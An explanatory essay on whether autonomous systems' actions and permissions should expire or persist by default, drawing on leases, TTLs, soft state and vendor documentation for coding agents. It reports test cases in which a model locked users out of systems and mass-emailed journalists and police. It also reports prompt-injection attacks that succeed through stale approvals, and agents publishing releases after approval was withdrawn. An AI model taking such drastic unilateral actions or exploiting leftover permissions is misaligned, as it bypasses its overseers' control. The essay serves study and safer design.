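# Should the actions of autonomous systems expire by default or persist by default?

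## What does it mean for an action to lapse or persist by default?

An autonomous system is software, or a software-controlled machine, that acts without a person approving each step. Security programs cut devices off from company networks, purchasing programs place orders, and AI agents (language models that can operate tools such as email, databases and web browsers) do some of both. Many of these actions, such as a block on an account, an open order or a scheduled task, stay in effect after the program has moved on to other work. Somebody therefore has to decide what happens to each one if no human looks at it again.

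Under an *expiry default*, an action ends after a set time, its *term*, unless someone confirms it. Under a *persistence default*, it stays in force until someone ends it. Confirming an action is called *renewal* and starts a new term. When an action expires, things return to a condition called the *lapse state*. Both defaults existed in law before computers. Most statutes stay in force until a legislature repeals them, while a statute with a sunset clause ends on a set date unless the legislature extends it.

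### A block at 2 a.m.

Suppose a manufacturer runs a security agent on its network. At 2 a.m. the agent detects a supplier's server sending an unusual number of requests to an internal machine. It files an alert and adds a firewall rule that drops all traffic from the supplier's address. The night analyst is busy, the morning shift starts with newer alerts, and nobody opens this one for a month.

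If rules expire by default after 24 hours, this one disappears at 2 a.m. on Wednesday. If the alarm was false (say the supplier had moved a backup job to the night), the supplier has lost one day of connection and nobody at the manufacturer had to restore it. If an intruder was operating the supplier's server, the intruder has lost one day and has the rest of the month to try again. The agent may catch the second attempt, or may miss it if the intruder has learned to be harder to detect.

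With a persistence default, the rule is still there a month later and still keeps out any intruder. But if the alarm was false, the supplier's stock updates have failed for a month. Because a firewall that drops traffic sends back no explanation, the supplier's staff see only timeouts and may look for the fault in their own equipment. If the alarm was right but the supplier cleaned its server within the week, the block protects the manufacturer for one week and only costs it money for the next three. Neither default handles this last case well unless a person checks whether the block is still needed.

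In *Auto-Color Backdoor*, Rayner and Finn (2025), analysts at the security firm Darktrace, describe a real case at a US chemicals company that used the firm's product to restrict devices automatically. On April 27, 2025, the product detected an attack on an internet-facing device and limited the device to its normal pattern of connections for 30 minutes. The device downloaded a malicious script about ten hours later, and the main malware roughly a day after the first intrusion. Darktrace's analysts then investigated and extended the earlier restrictions by 24 hours, which gave the customer time to clean up. The 30-minute restriction had expired long before the analysts stepped in. It is less clear whether a longer restriction would have stopped the script, because the device's ordinary traffic was still allowed and the account comes from the product's vendor.

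### Restrictions and commitments

The block is a *restriction*, an action that stops someone or something from doing what they otherwise could. Freezing an account and suspending a user are restrictions too. A *commitment* is an action, such as an order, offer, booking or contract, that binds the system's user to someone else.

Restrictions and commitments have different effects when they end. The manufacturer can lift its own block at any time, and the supplier will usually be glad. But if the manufacturer's software lets an order lapse, the supplier may already have bought steel to fill it. Some designers already treat commitments separately. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, lets agents carry out low-risk, reversible operations automatically but requires explicit human confirmation for those that bear real-world commitments, such as signing contracts and transferring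 funds. The distinction is not always clear, because a restriction can break a commitment somebody else made. For example, a block on a supplier's address may stop deliveries promised in a contract.

### Grant, action, effect

Three things in the example can each have a lifetime, and people often confuse them. The *grant* is the permission someone gave the agent to add firewall rules. The *action* is what the agent did with that permission, which was to put the block in force. The *effects* are what followed, such as missed stock updates and perhaps a production line short of parts.

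Now suppose the manufacturer was only trying the agent out, and revokes its credentials after two weeks. The block stays, because a firewall applies the rules in its table, and an ordinary firewall does not check whether the program that wrote a rule still has permission to write new ones. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines "revoke" as taking away previously authorized access. The definition does not cover what the holder has already done with that access. An AI agent that exists for four minutes can leave a rule that lasts for years. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that many agents are short-lived workers whose actions have durable effects.

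Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls the last point at which a system can still withhold an effect the "commit boundary". Ending a grant after that point does not undo the action, and ending it earlier can prevent the action only if something checks the grant at the boundary. In one of the paper's experiments, coding agents fixed bugs, tested the fixes and then tried to publish them after the owner had withdrawn approval. A publishing service that checked only whether the target had changed let through all twelve of the withdrawn production releases from three of the models, while a service that checked the approval at the moment of publication let through none.

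An agent may also have started an action that has not yet taken effect. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a task that has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside service. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token (the digital credential it presents to other services) and sees the process exit. Even though all three steps succeed, a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a real effect. In their tests, the late effect went through in both runs that relied on cancellation alone, but failed where the receiving service itself refused anything that depended on the retired permission. The test suite is small, with 17 registered outcomes, so it shows that the gap exists but not how often it matters in practice.

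Effects are the hardest to end. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that revoking access cannot recall information that a recipient already has. It also describes a request that times out with its outcome unknown. Revoking the grant prevents a retry but does not show whether the original request went through. *Law at the Speed of AI*, a 2026 proposal for a legal architecture for AI agents, similarly treats revocation as the end of an agent's authority and leaves the legal position of its earlier acts to the terms of the revocation document. Whoever ends a grant therefore has to specify separately what happens to the actions already taken under it.

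### Three arrangements, and what silence does in each

A human can step in before or after the system acts, and the default when no one responds can be for or against the action. For the 2 a.m. block, this gives three basic arrangements.

| Arrangement | Until a human answers | If no human ever answers |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | No block | No block; the request ends or stays pending |
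| Action now, lapse unless confirmed | Block in force for its term | Block ends with the term |
| Action now, persistence until revoked | Block in force | Block stays |

Requiring approval before an action seems cautious. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing AI agents in companies, does this for certain actions, such as permanently blocking a bank account. An approved action continues and a rejected one terminates. If the request times out, the action either terminates or goes on hold, as the organisation chooses. Holding a request has some risk, because one that waits for a month can be approved on facts that are a month old.

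If a security block needs approval first, though, a missing response leaves the system unprotected. Heinemeyer (2019), in *Containing Cyber Threats with Autonomous Response*, describes a ransomware attack on a company that had set Darktrace's product to ask before acting. The software recommended a block at the first suspicious download and stronger ones as the attack spread, but no approval came in time, so the attack went unblocked. It lasted five days, and by the end at least 40 devices were encrypting files. Heinemeyer, who writes for the vendor, says the first block would have stopped the attack, but this can't be tested.

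*Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on AI in software security, draws the general lesson that some decisions, such as quarantining a machine that is sending data out, must be made before anyone can consult a person. It proposes that an accountable person define in advance a class of actions that an automated system may take at speed, all of which must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate.

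However, reversibility is a weaker property than expiry. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for a security agent, restricts the agent to reversible countermeasures when it acts alone and makes it write a reversal script for each one, which an analyst can run with a single click. The script makes a countermeasure easy to undo, but on its own it leaves the persistence default in place, because the countermeasure continues until someone runs the script.

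Network engineers have long used the middle arrangement. An engineer who changes the settings of a distant router can accidentally cut off their own connection, leaving them unable to log in and fix the mistake. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF*, a manual page for the company's network devices, describes a safeguard in which the device applies the change at once and waits for confirmation. If none arrives within 600 seconds, the device restores the previous configuration, and the engineer regains access. The internet standard for configuring such devices, as quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2013), requires this reversal.

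Expiry suits the router case unusually well because an engineer who does not confirm has quite possibly lost the connection, which is the failure that the reversal repairs. Silence after the 2 a.m. block shows only that nobody answered, and is not evidence about the supplier.

If a designer does nothing, an action persists until someone revokes it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on long-lived AI agents, found that the literature has mechanisms to grant and check permissions but almost none to revoke them dynamically or let them expire. The finding covers only grants, but blocks and orders probably persist for the same reason, which is that someone has to build a way to end them.

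### Five design choices

"The block expires" is an incomplete specification. Five further choices decide what the expiry does in practice.

The right length for the term depends on how long a person needs to answer. Ten minutes is enough in the router example because the engineer only has to check that they can still log in. An analyst who has to reach a supplier's technical staff needs longer. If the term ends before anyone could plausibly have answered, the human has no real say.

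Systems also differ in who may renew an action. According to Nokia's documentation, its routers accept a confirmation only from the session that made the change, unless the engineer attached a token to the change beforehand. Other products are less strict. Darktrace's tool catalogue of November 2026 includes a function that "clears, confirms, extends, or reactivates" certain automatic responses, and customers can make this function available to an AI assistant. If an assistant can extend a restriction, a renewal doesn't prove that a person reviewed it.

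Someone also has to choose the lapse state. For the router, it is the previous configuration. For the supplier, it could be full access as before or something narrower, such as a connection that carries only stock updates. Some actions, such as wiping data, have no lapse state. An expiry default would not help there, because letting the action expire would not restore the data.

Another design choice is who gets a warning before the term ends. The analyst is the obvious person to warn, but one who ignored the alert may well ignore the reminder too. The supplier has a strong reason to respond, but if an intruder controls the supplier's mail, the intruder also learns when to come back.

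Last, something has to end the action when its term runs out. The router does this itself, so the reversal works even when the engineer's connection is gone. But if the security agent has to remove its own firewall rules, it can't do so once the manufacturer revokes its credentials, and a block with a 24-hour term becomes permanent. Software engineers often avoid this problem by writing the end date into the right itself, which is called a lease.

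### Fail open and fail closed

Engineers say that a safeguard *fails open* if it lets everything through when it stops working, and *fails closed* if it lets nothing through. An electric door lock that releases when the power goes out fails open, which helps people escape a fire but would leave a vault unlocked. In computer security, "failing open" is a criticism. MITRE D3FEND's *Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')*, an entry in a catalogue of security weaknesses, defines it as falling back, after an error, to a state less secure than other available options.

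Like an error, a planned expiry can fail open or fail closed, depending on what expires. When the block on the supplier expires, traffic resumes, so the expiry fails open. When the agent's permission to place orders expires, the orders stop, so the expiry fails closed. The same timer removes a protection in the first case and a source of danger in the second. Persistence has the opposite effects, since a forgotten block keeps all traffic out and a forgotten permission keeps letting orders through.

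"Open" and "closed" describe whether traffic or orders can flow, and either state can cause harm. If the 2 a.m. alarm was false, the block itself was doing the damage, and failing open stops it. Choosing whether an action should expire or persist by default therefore requires knowing what the action was protecting and from whom.

### The case for each default

One argument for expiry is that nobody knew much at 2 a.m., when the agent blocked the supplier based on a few minutes of traffic. Nobody decided that the block should still be in place in week four, and if it expires by default, nobody has to discover and remove it. A wrong block lasts no longer than a limit known in advance. People spend effort only on the blocks worth keeping, which saves work if most alarms are false. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) reports a similar problem with permissions in eight production agents, where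 a user's consent outlasted the circumstances that justified it.

Defenders of persistence can argue that an analyst's silence is ambiguous. The record is equally blank whether the analyst was overworked, was asleep, or read the alert and agreed with it. If a block expires by default, that silence removes a protection, and an attacker who learns the term can wait for it to end. A mistaken block is also more likely to be reported than a mistaken expiry, because a supplier who cannot connect will eventually call someone, at least if the supplier can work out whom to call, while an intruder who has regained access will not.

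## How long do the permissions and actions of today's AI agents last?

Coding agents run commands on the user's computer, and most ask before running one that could change something. The user can give an agent permission to stop asking, but the vendor has already decided how long that permission lasts.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, how long a permission lasts depends on what the user approved. Permission to edit files ends with the session. Permission to run a command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, is saved in a settings file and covers every later session in the same code repository. A table by Anthropic lists this duration as "permanently per project directory and command". A command can do more damage than an edit, but a saved command rule is fairly narrow. Claude Code offers to save one only when its prompt can show the user everything the rule would allow.

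Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also keeps command approvals. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, when a user adds a command to the allow list, a line is added to a rules file and future runs skip the prompt. Each rule has a command pattern and a decision (allow, ask or forbid), and can also include a justification and test examples. Rules have no field for an end date, so a user who wants to allow a command for one afternoon has to remember to delete the rule afterward. By default, Codex can also propose a rule itself, which the user only has to accept.

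Persistent approvals let an agent work unattended. An agent that reaches a permission prompt at 3 a.m. stops until somebody wakes up. For tasks scheduled in its desktop app, Anthropic therefore advises users to run a new task once by hand and choose "always allow" at each prompt. The app saves these approvals with the task and lists them on a page where the user can revoke them. If the approvals expired after a week, the task would stall in its second week, probably without anyone noticing at first.

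### Recurring tasks

Claude Code applies both defaults to recurring tasks, which the agent repeats on a schedule. If a developer asks Claude in an open session to check a build every 20 minutes, the task runs one last time seven days after its creation and then deletes itself. Anthropic explains that this limit "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run." A developer who needs the task for longer can recreate it before the deadline, or set it up in the desktop app or on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic describes both desktop and server tasks as persistent across restarts, and server tasks run even when the user's computer is off.

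The seven-day limit is fairly new. *Claude Code Deep Dive* (the-gigi, 2026) reported that the limit was three days in March 2026, and closing a session at that time removed all its tasks. Claude Code now restores most unexpired tasks when the user resumes the session. The limit is probably better understood as an estimate of how long people want a loop to run than as a measured safety limit.

The last run does not prompt anyone to renew the task, and Claude itself operates the tools that could recreate it. Anthropic is stricter in the desktop app, where a task can change its own schedule or instructions only if a person starts the run and approves the change each time.

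Claude Code has another timer for loops in which the model chooses when to run next. If a run ends and Claude has neither scheduled another nor stopped the loop, the program starts one more run about 20 minutes later. If Claude doesn't schedule another during that run either, the loop ends.

Other vendors set different limits. The table draws on documentation from Anthropic and Qoder, WorkBuddy's *Scheduled Tasks*, and OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* and *Automations*. For Microsoft's product, it draws on A Guide to Cloud, an unofficial study guide.

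| Product | What ends a recurring task if the user does nothing |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, in a session | Seven days, then one last run |
| Claude Code, desktop or cloud | No fixed term |
| Qoder | Seven days |
| WorkBuddy | Three days, then one last run |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A set number of runs, up to 15 |
| ChatGPT | Possible pause for inactivity; a task can be set to "Never end" |
| Codex automations | No fixed term |

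Copilot's limit, unlike the others, counts runs. Fifteen runs last about two weeks for a daily summary and more than three months for a weekly one. This kind of limit caps how much unreviewed work the agent can produce, whatever the schedule. Microsoft confirms that prompts scheduled during the feature's preview run until they expire, but does not give the number of runs.

ChatGPT takes a milder approach by pausing inactive tasks, which their owners can resume without having to write them again. OpenAI does not specify how many days of inactivity lead to a pause. A task also pauses when it reaches an action that needs approval, such as sending a message, until the user reviews the action. Some tasks start without a request from the user. For example, connecting a bank account to ChatGPT's finance feature may create a weekly update, and a user who doesn't want it has to pause or delete it.

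For automations that return to the same Codex conversation, OpenAI advises users to include in the instructions when the agent should stop. A condition such as "stop when the deployment finishes" can fit the work better than a fixed number of days, but unlike Claude Code's seven-day timer, it relies on the model to detect when the condition has been met.

Several vendors also cap the number of tasks. ChatGPT allows between 3 and 15 active tasks, depending on the plan, and Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* lists a limit of 50. Users have to clear out old tasks only when they have reached the cap and want to add another, so someone with two forgotten tasks and no plans for more never has to remove them.

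### What saved approvals let through

A forgotten loop mostly wastes money and clutters an inbox, but a forgotten approval can be worse because someone other than the user may benefit from it. *When Consent Outlives Context*, the September 2026 study of eight production agents, measured how much worse it can be.

The researchers read the agents' source code to see how a click on "allow" becomes a stored rule, then checked their reading by repeating approved actions with one detail changed. Four of the eight agents turn an approval into a lasting rule that allows later actions. Goose's rule keeps only the name of the tool. Gemini CLI keeps the first word of the command, so approving a change to one file's access settings also approves that command for other files. Codex keeps the opening words of the command, and OpenCode keeps the exact command and limits the rule to the project. In the case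 the researchers traced through Codex, the stored rule did not include the task, the project or the reason for the approval, and it still applied when the agent later worked on a different project.

Broad rules accumulate quickly in some agents. The researchers took actions that would need approval from a new user and counted how many went through without a prompt once the agent had a history of ordinary tasks. Goose let all of them through after one task. Gemini CLI let through 12 percent after one task, 44 percent after two and 84 percent after 64. After 64 tasks, Codex let through 12 percent and OpenCode 11 percent.

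These figures matter for choosing an expiry period, although the study measured histories in tasks and did not test time limits. A seven-day expiry would do little for Goose users, because their first task of the week already opens access to everything. It would help more with Gemini CLI, at least for people who use it only a few times a week. There is less to gain with Codex, because its approvals overlap little with later actions.

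To see what an attacker could gain, the researchers used AgentDojo, a set of test cases in which attackers plant text in an email or document to turn an agent against its user. They ran 508 cases on six language models and simulated the agents' approval rules. When the agent had no approvals from earlier tasks, no attack succeeded. With approvals left over from 64 ordinary tasks, attacks succeeded in 35.1 percent of cases for the worst-affected model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and in 11 to 28 percent for three others. These four models attempted the harmful action about as often as before, or in Gemini's case less often, but the old approvals now allowed it. Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5 hardly ever attempted it, so the success rate of attacks on them stayed near zero whatever the user had approved.

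Narrowing what each approval covered removed most of the increase. For the four affected models, the success rate after 64 tasks was 11 to 35 percent when an approval covered a whole tool. It fell to between 2 and 12 percent when the approval covered only similar targets, such as addresses at the same email domain, and to between 1 and 4 percent when it covered only the exact recipient, file or account. The rate was zero when approvals ended with the task.

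The zero is weaker evidence of protection than it looks, because every attack in the set needed an action outside the user's current task, and the experiment treated each new permission prompt as a refusal. A real user might have clicked "allow" again. Ending approvals with the task also removes their whole benefit, since the user must answer the same question in every task.

The researchers also tested Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose directly, on 55 cases where the approved command stayed the same but something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. Saved approvals raised the attack success rate by 24.9 percentage points on average. Goose was affected most and Codex least. Both ran the same model, so a likely cause of the difference is how they match approvals. The largest increases, of 30 to 90 points, came from a category with only two cases, so the exact numbers deserve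 little weight. But the result shows why precise matching is not enough, since a rule can match a command exactly and still allow something the user never saw.

### Asking again, and how often

Surapani and colleagues discuss "authorization decay", the way an approval loses force as time passes and the work moves on. They warn that asking users to renew their approval too often tires them, and that they then protect themselves by granting broad standing approvals. A vendor that makes approvals expire too quickly can therefore end up with more "always allow" permissions than before. How quickly is too quickly is an empirical question, and the answer surely differs between a developer who sits in front of the agent all day and a manager who looks at it once a month.

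Recent proposals try to make lifetimes explicit without constantly asking for approval. They also address delegation, because agents often pass part of their work to other agents, along with permission to do it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) gives each permission a time-to-live (TTL), which is how long it remains valid. An agent that passes on a permission may shorten its TTL but not extend it. The last agent in the chain can use only unexpired permissions that every agent above it currently holds.

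Say a manager lets a planning agent read invoices until 5 p.m., and the planner passes this on to a second agent until 2 p.m. The second agent stops at 2 p.m. If the manager's grant had ended at noon, both agents would have stopped at noon, whatever the planner had written. In general, the permission at the end of the chain lasts until the earliest expiry time anywhere in it:

$$t_{\text{end}} = \min(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$$

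An agent that needs authority for a month gets it through a series of renewals, each with its own record. This leaves evidence of who extended the authority and when, which a single month-long permission would not. Tallam built the part of the system that makes these decisions, and it applied the rule correctly in every trial, within millionths of a second. Tallam has yet to test it with live agents. The unsolved problem is human either way, because a person who has to renew a permission thirty times may stop reading the requests after the third.

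*The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock published by the network company Cloudflare, gives each run of an agent a digital credential that expires no later than the task does, often within minutes. The system can renew the credential while the task runs, but renewal can't extend the task's maximum lifetime or restore a permission that the system has removed. Certain events trigger such removals. For example, an agent that has read confidential ledgers may lose the ability to contact outside addresses for the rest of the task. Silverlock argues that people should approve only exceptional decisions, because a person who has to approve every step starts clicking by reflex.

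Under this design, credentials expire but the templates used to issue them persist. Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a company's accounts every night. Tonight's credential expires by the time the run ends, and tomorrow the scheduler issues another from the same template, which a person defined once. Silverlock suggests reviewing templates for permissions that have gone unused over many successful runs and proposing their removal to a policy owner, who decides. He notes that an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. If the policy owner never responds, the permission stays, so a template's permissions still persist by default.

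*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) puts the expiry date on the higher-level decision instead. The matrix is a table with one row per workflow, where a security team records how independently the AI may act, who answers for it, where a person can step in, what could still go wrong, and what reopens the decision, including the date on which the row expires. Security teams already grant policy exceptions with expiry dates, so the practice should be familiar. The table doesn't enforce the expiry by itself. Zeltser asks teams to enforce each row through the settings of their tools, or through a manual check where the tools can't do it, which brings back the risk that nobody does the check.

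Silverlock's and Zeltser's designs could work together, with a credential that lasts minutes under a policy that lasts perhaps a year. Both still use dates or task boundaries as a proxy for what matters, whether the reasons for the permission still hold. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, tries to track those reasons directly. In his example, a company has tested a trading agent under normal market conditions and allows it to trade alone. When the market is severely disrupted, the tests no longer apply, so the system restricts the agent to smaller positions or to trades that a person approves, even though the agent and its credentials have not changed. An order the agent queued before the disruption needs fresh authorization before it can go out.

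A one-hour limit would be too long for this agent if the market crashed in the second minute, and needlessly short in a calm month. The weakness of Shajari's approach is that someone has to list in advance which changes matter and build a way to detect them. His tests cover one simulated trading setting, where volatility and liquidity are easy to measure. It would be harder to detect that a supplier's server is clean again, or that a user has changed their mind. An expiry date is crude in such cases, but it doesn't require anyone to predict which changes will matter.

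### Few clocks on what the agent has done

All four proposals limit what an agent may do next. In the case of the security agent that blocked a supplier at 2 a.m., Silverlock's credential would expire when the agent finished responding to the alert, and Tallam's TTL would run out at about the same time. Under Zeltser's row, the manufacturer would have to reconsider, on a known date, whether the agent should be blocking suppliers. The supplier would still be cut off afterward. Tallam's system can roll back a completed action in response to a problem, and Zeltser's rows specify a point at which a person can do so, but in both designs something other than the passage of time has to trigger the reversal.

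Claude Code's seven-day loop is closer to an expiring action, because the scheduled task itself ends. But this stops only future runs. Any comments the loop has left on a colleague's code and any changes it has pushed remain. Records also remain when a user deletes a scheduled task by hand in the desktop app, which archives the sessions the task created and leaves the folder with its instructions on disk.

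This is probably partly because a vendor controls its own permission file and scheduler, while the effects of an action sit in systems that belong to someone else, such as a firewall, a mail server or a customer's order book. It may also be because coding agents, which have the most detailed documentation, mostly produce files, and people want bug fixes to last. The gap matters more for restrictions, and models have already imposed some without being specifically told to.

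The best-known account is in Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports on the model's testing. Testers placed the model in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a command line, and told it in general terms to take initiative. The model frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems it could reach and sending mass emails to journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that such interventions could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information, and advised users to be careful with instructions that invite such boldness. Because these were test scenarios, they show that the model could act this way but don't establish how often it does so in ordinary use.

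Anthropic has also given Claude Code a tool that lets the model end a conversation. According to the company's documentation on permissions, a user's rules can't make the model ask before using this tool, and can't remove it while any other tool remains. If the model ends a conversation by mistake, the harm is limited because the user can open a new session.

A lockout is much harder to recover from. Suppose an agent concludes from a misleading spreadsheet that the finance director is committing fraud, and disables the director's account. The director may well be the person who would have reviewed the agent's actions, in which case nobody responds because of the lockout itself. This resembles the case of the engineer who cuts off their own connection to a router, and is a reason to let the lockout expire. But if the director really was committing fraud, its expiry gives them back their access.

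## How do leases and time-to-live values work in software?

File servers in the 1980s had a milder version of the finance director's lockout, because the only machine that could lift a restriction was sometimes out of reach. Many office workstations shared one server, and each kept a cache, a set of recently used files copied into its own memory, to avoid fetching them again. The copies were safe to use only if the server guaranteed not to change a file before telling every workstation that held a copy. If one of those workstations crashed, the server could not reach it or cancel the guarantee. *Using Leases to Support Server-Driven Consistency in Large-Scale Systems*, by Yin, Alvisi and colleagues, explains that a server that waits for every workstation to acknowledge a change may then wait indefinitely.

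Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, found that earlier systems had mostly chosen one of two extremes: workstations checked with the server before using a copy, or they relied on the server to notify them of changes. The Andrew file system tried both. Its prototype used checks, which overloaded the server as the system grew. The revised version used notifications, and if the server could not reach a workstation, it made the change anyway. That workstation could keep using an outdated copy until its next routine check, which came every ten minutes.

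### A lease, step by step

Gray and Cheriton proposed giving the guarantee a time limit, which made it a lease. In their system, until a workstation's lease on a file expires, the server may not change the file without that workstation's approval.

Suppose a workstation runs a typesetting program stored on the server. The server sends the program with a lease of ten seconds. Five seconds later the user runs the program again, and the workstation uses its own copy without contacting the server. Twelve seconds after the first run, the user runs it a third time. The lease has expired, so the workstation must first request an extension. The server grants another ten seconds and, if the program has changed, sends the new version.

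At second 15 an administrator submits an update. The server requests approval from the workstation, which discards its copy and sends approval, and the server installs the update within milliseconds. If the workstation has crashed, the server waits until the lease expires at second 22 before installing the update. The server grants no new leases on the program while the update is waiting, because a steady stream of readers could otherwise postpone it forever.

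The server can also crash and lose its list of leases. Gray and Cheriton suggest that it save to disk only the longest term it has granted, though it could save every lease. After restarting, the server refuses all changes for that long, by which time every old lease has expired. With ten-second terms, this adds ten seconds to the recovery.

A lease can end without the server and workstation communicating, but their clocks have to agree fairly well. If the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the server may change a file while the workstation is still using its copy. A slow server clock or a fast workstation clock only causes some unnecessary messages, because the workstation stops using its copy too early.

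### How long should the term be?

A short term limits the delay after a crash, but workstations have to renew more often. Gray and Cheriton built a small mathematical model of this trade-off. It has one server, one file and $N$ workstations. Each workstation reads the file $R$ times per second and writes to it $W$ times per second, and $S$ workstations hold a copy at the moment of a write. A message takes $m_{prop}$ seconds to travel and $m_{proc}$ seconds to process at each end. The server grants a term of $t_s$ seconds, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin for disagreement between clocks. The workstation can use only the effective term $t_c$:

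$$t_c = \max\left(0,\; t_s - (m_{prop} + 2m_{proc}) - \varepsilon\right)$$

Part of the term has passed by the time the lease arrives, and the workstation stops using the lease early by the safety margin. If the server grants a term shorter than these two deductions combined, the usable term $t_c$ is zero. Such a lease is worse than no lease, because writers must still wait for approval and readers gain nothing.

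The number of messages per second that the server handles to keep the copies consistent is

$$\frac{2NR}{1 + R\,t_c} + NSW$$

The first part counts renewals. Without leases, every read takes a request and a reply, or $2NR$ messages in total. With leases, one renewal covers the read that prompted it and about $R\,t_c$ further reads. The second part counts approvals. Each of the $NW$ writes per second takes $S$ messages when other workstations hold copies and none when nobody shares the file.

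A lease is worthwhile if the total is lower than $2NR$. To simplify the comparison, Gray and Cheriton define a benefit factor, $\alpha = 2R/(SW)$, which is high when reads greatly outnumber writes and few workstations share the file. Rearranging the inequality shows that a lease reduces the load if

$$\alpha > 1 \quad\text{and}\quad t_c > \frac{1}{R(\alpha - 1)}$$

To put numbers into the model, they recorded the file traffic of one workstation while it recompiled a program. It made 0.864 reads per second, or about one every 1.2 seconds. For an unshared file, the formula then gives these results:

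| Effective term | Renewal messages, compared with no lease |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 54% |
| 2 seconds | 37% |
| 5 seconds | 19% |
| 10 seconds | 10% |
| 30 seconds | 4% |
| 60 seconds | 2% |

Renewals had made up 30 percent of the server's traffic, so a ten-second term cut total traffic by 27 percent. Traffic was then only 4.5 percent higher than with a lease that never ends. Most of the saving therefore comes from the first few seconds, and a longer term mainly lengthens the delay after a crash.

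Leases become less useful as more workstations share a file. According to emptysqua.re's *Leases*, a review of the paper, reads made up 96 percent of the recorded workload, which implies about 0.036 writes per second. If ten workstations share a file, $\alpha$ is about 4.8, and any effective term above roughly a third of a second reduces the load. With fifty, $\alpha$ is below 1 and no lease helps, because the server sends more messages asking for approval than it saves on renewals.

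The evidence for the ten-second figure is weak. The recording covered a single workstation, so the results for shared files are estimates, and the reviewer at emptysqua.re doubts that a modern journal would accept the evaluation. But the formula depends mainly on $R\,t_c$, the number of further uses that fit into one term, and it applies well beyond file servers. Nine further uses per term eliminate 90 percent of the renewals, whether they take ten seconds or nine days. Slower renewals favor somewhat longer terms. On a network where a round trip takes a tenth of a second, a ten-second term made responses 10.1 percent slower than an endless one, and a 30-second term made them 3.6 percent slower. A person takes minutes to review each renewal, so terms that depend on people need to be far longer.

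### Renewing without a reason

A workstation can also renew its leases before they expire, which spares the user a short wait at the next read. Gray and Cheriton point out that an idle workstation then keeps renewing leases on files nobody is reading, and other workstations must wait for its approval before changing them. The lease still protects against a crashed workstation, but it no longer shows that anybody needs the file.

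For system files, which are widely read but rarely changed, Gray and Cheriton have the server renew leases by regularly broadcasting an extension that covers whole directories. To update a file, the server leaves it out of the next broadcast and waits for the current term to end. This lets the server take back a right from hundreds of workstations without contacting any of them. The same method works for any right that lapses unless its grantor renews it.

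Leases worked less well on the early web, where a reader might return to a page only after several minutes. A ten-second lease would have expired by then, while a lease of several hours could delay changes for hours. Yin and colleagues combined a long lease on each item with a short lease on the whole group of items. A reader needs both leases, and the server can make a change as soon as either expires. In simulations based on recorded web traffic, a version of this scheme used 40 percent fewer messages than ordinary leases when both limited delays to 100 seconds.

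The same idea could apply to a security agent. Each of its firewall rules might have a term of a month, but all of them would also depend on a short lease that the agent renewed every minute. If the company removed the agent, the rules would end within a minute, but they would also end if an intruder crashed the agent.

### Time-to-live values

A time-to-live value (TTL) resembles a lease but guarantees less, because it only limits how long a copy of some data can be out of date. The best-known example is the domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. A name server attaches a TTL to each answer, and other computers may reuse the answer for that long. Unlike a server that has granted a lease, the name server can change the address at any time, and computers with the old answer keep using it until the TTL runs out.

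Permissions often work the same way. If a service checks only the expiry time on an agent's one-hour token, revoking the token after one minute does not stop the agent from using it there for the rest of the hour. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) argues that a time limit is a poor safeguard here because the possible damage grows with the agent's speed. During a 60-second TTL, a person who clicks twice a minute can take two more actions, while an agent that makes 50 requests per second can take 3,000.

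The paper proposes limiting the number of operations instead. If an agent has to check its permission again after every 20 actions, it can take at most 20 after a revocation, however fast it works. The cap on runs in Microsoft 365 Copilot follows similar logic. But an agent that has used 19 of its 20 actions and then sits idle for a year can still take one more, so it makes sense to combine the count with an expiry date.

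### Soft state and hard state

Network engineers call the two defaults *hard state* and *soft state*. State is the information that a network device stores about a connection or a reservation. Hard state stays until someone sends a message to remove it, and soft state disappears unless someone keeps refreshing it. Lecture notes from the University of Washington credit the term "soft state" to Clark, who wrote about the design of the internet in 1988.

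RSVP, a protocol for reserving network capacity, uses soft state. Suppose a video call reserves capacity on five routers. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Soft State* explains that refresh messages keep the reservation alive, and a router deletes the reservation if no refresh message arrives before a timeout. The caller's computer can also send a "teardown" message to end the reservation immediately. If the computer crashes, the routers recover the capacity after the timeout.

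Engineers argued for years about which approach was better, mostly from anecdote. *A Comparison of Hard-State and Soft-State Signaling Protocols* (Ji, Ge and colleagues, 2007, first presented in 2003) used a mathematical model to compare five designs by how many messages each needed and what share of the time the two ends of a connection held inconsistent state. One design was pure soft state, where only a timeout removes anything, and another was pure hard state. The other three were soft state with explicit removal messages, with reliable delivery of setup messages, or with reliable delivery of both setup and removal messages.

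*State*, Feldmann's lecture slides on the model, gives typical settings. A connection lasts 30 minutes on average, the sender refreshes it every 5 seconds, the receiver deletes it after 15 seconds without a refresh, and the network loses 2 percent of messages. The drawback of pure soft state here is that the receiver keeps the state until the timeout, even after the sender has finished. Those 15 seconds hardly matter after a half-hour connection, but they matter a lot after a one-minute connection.

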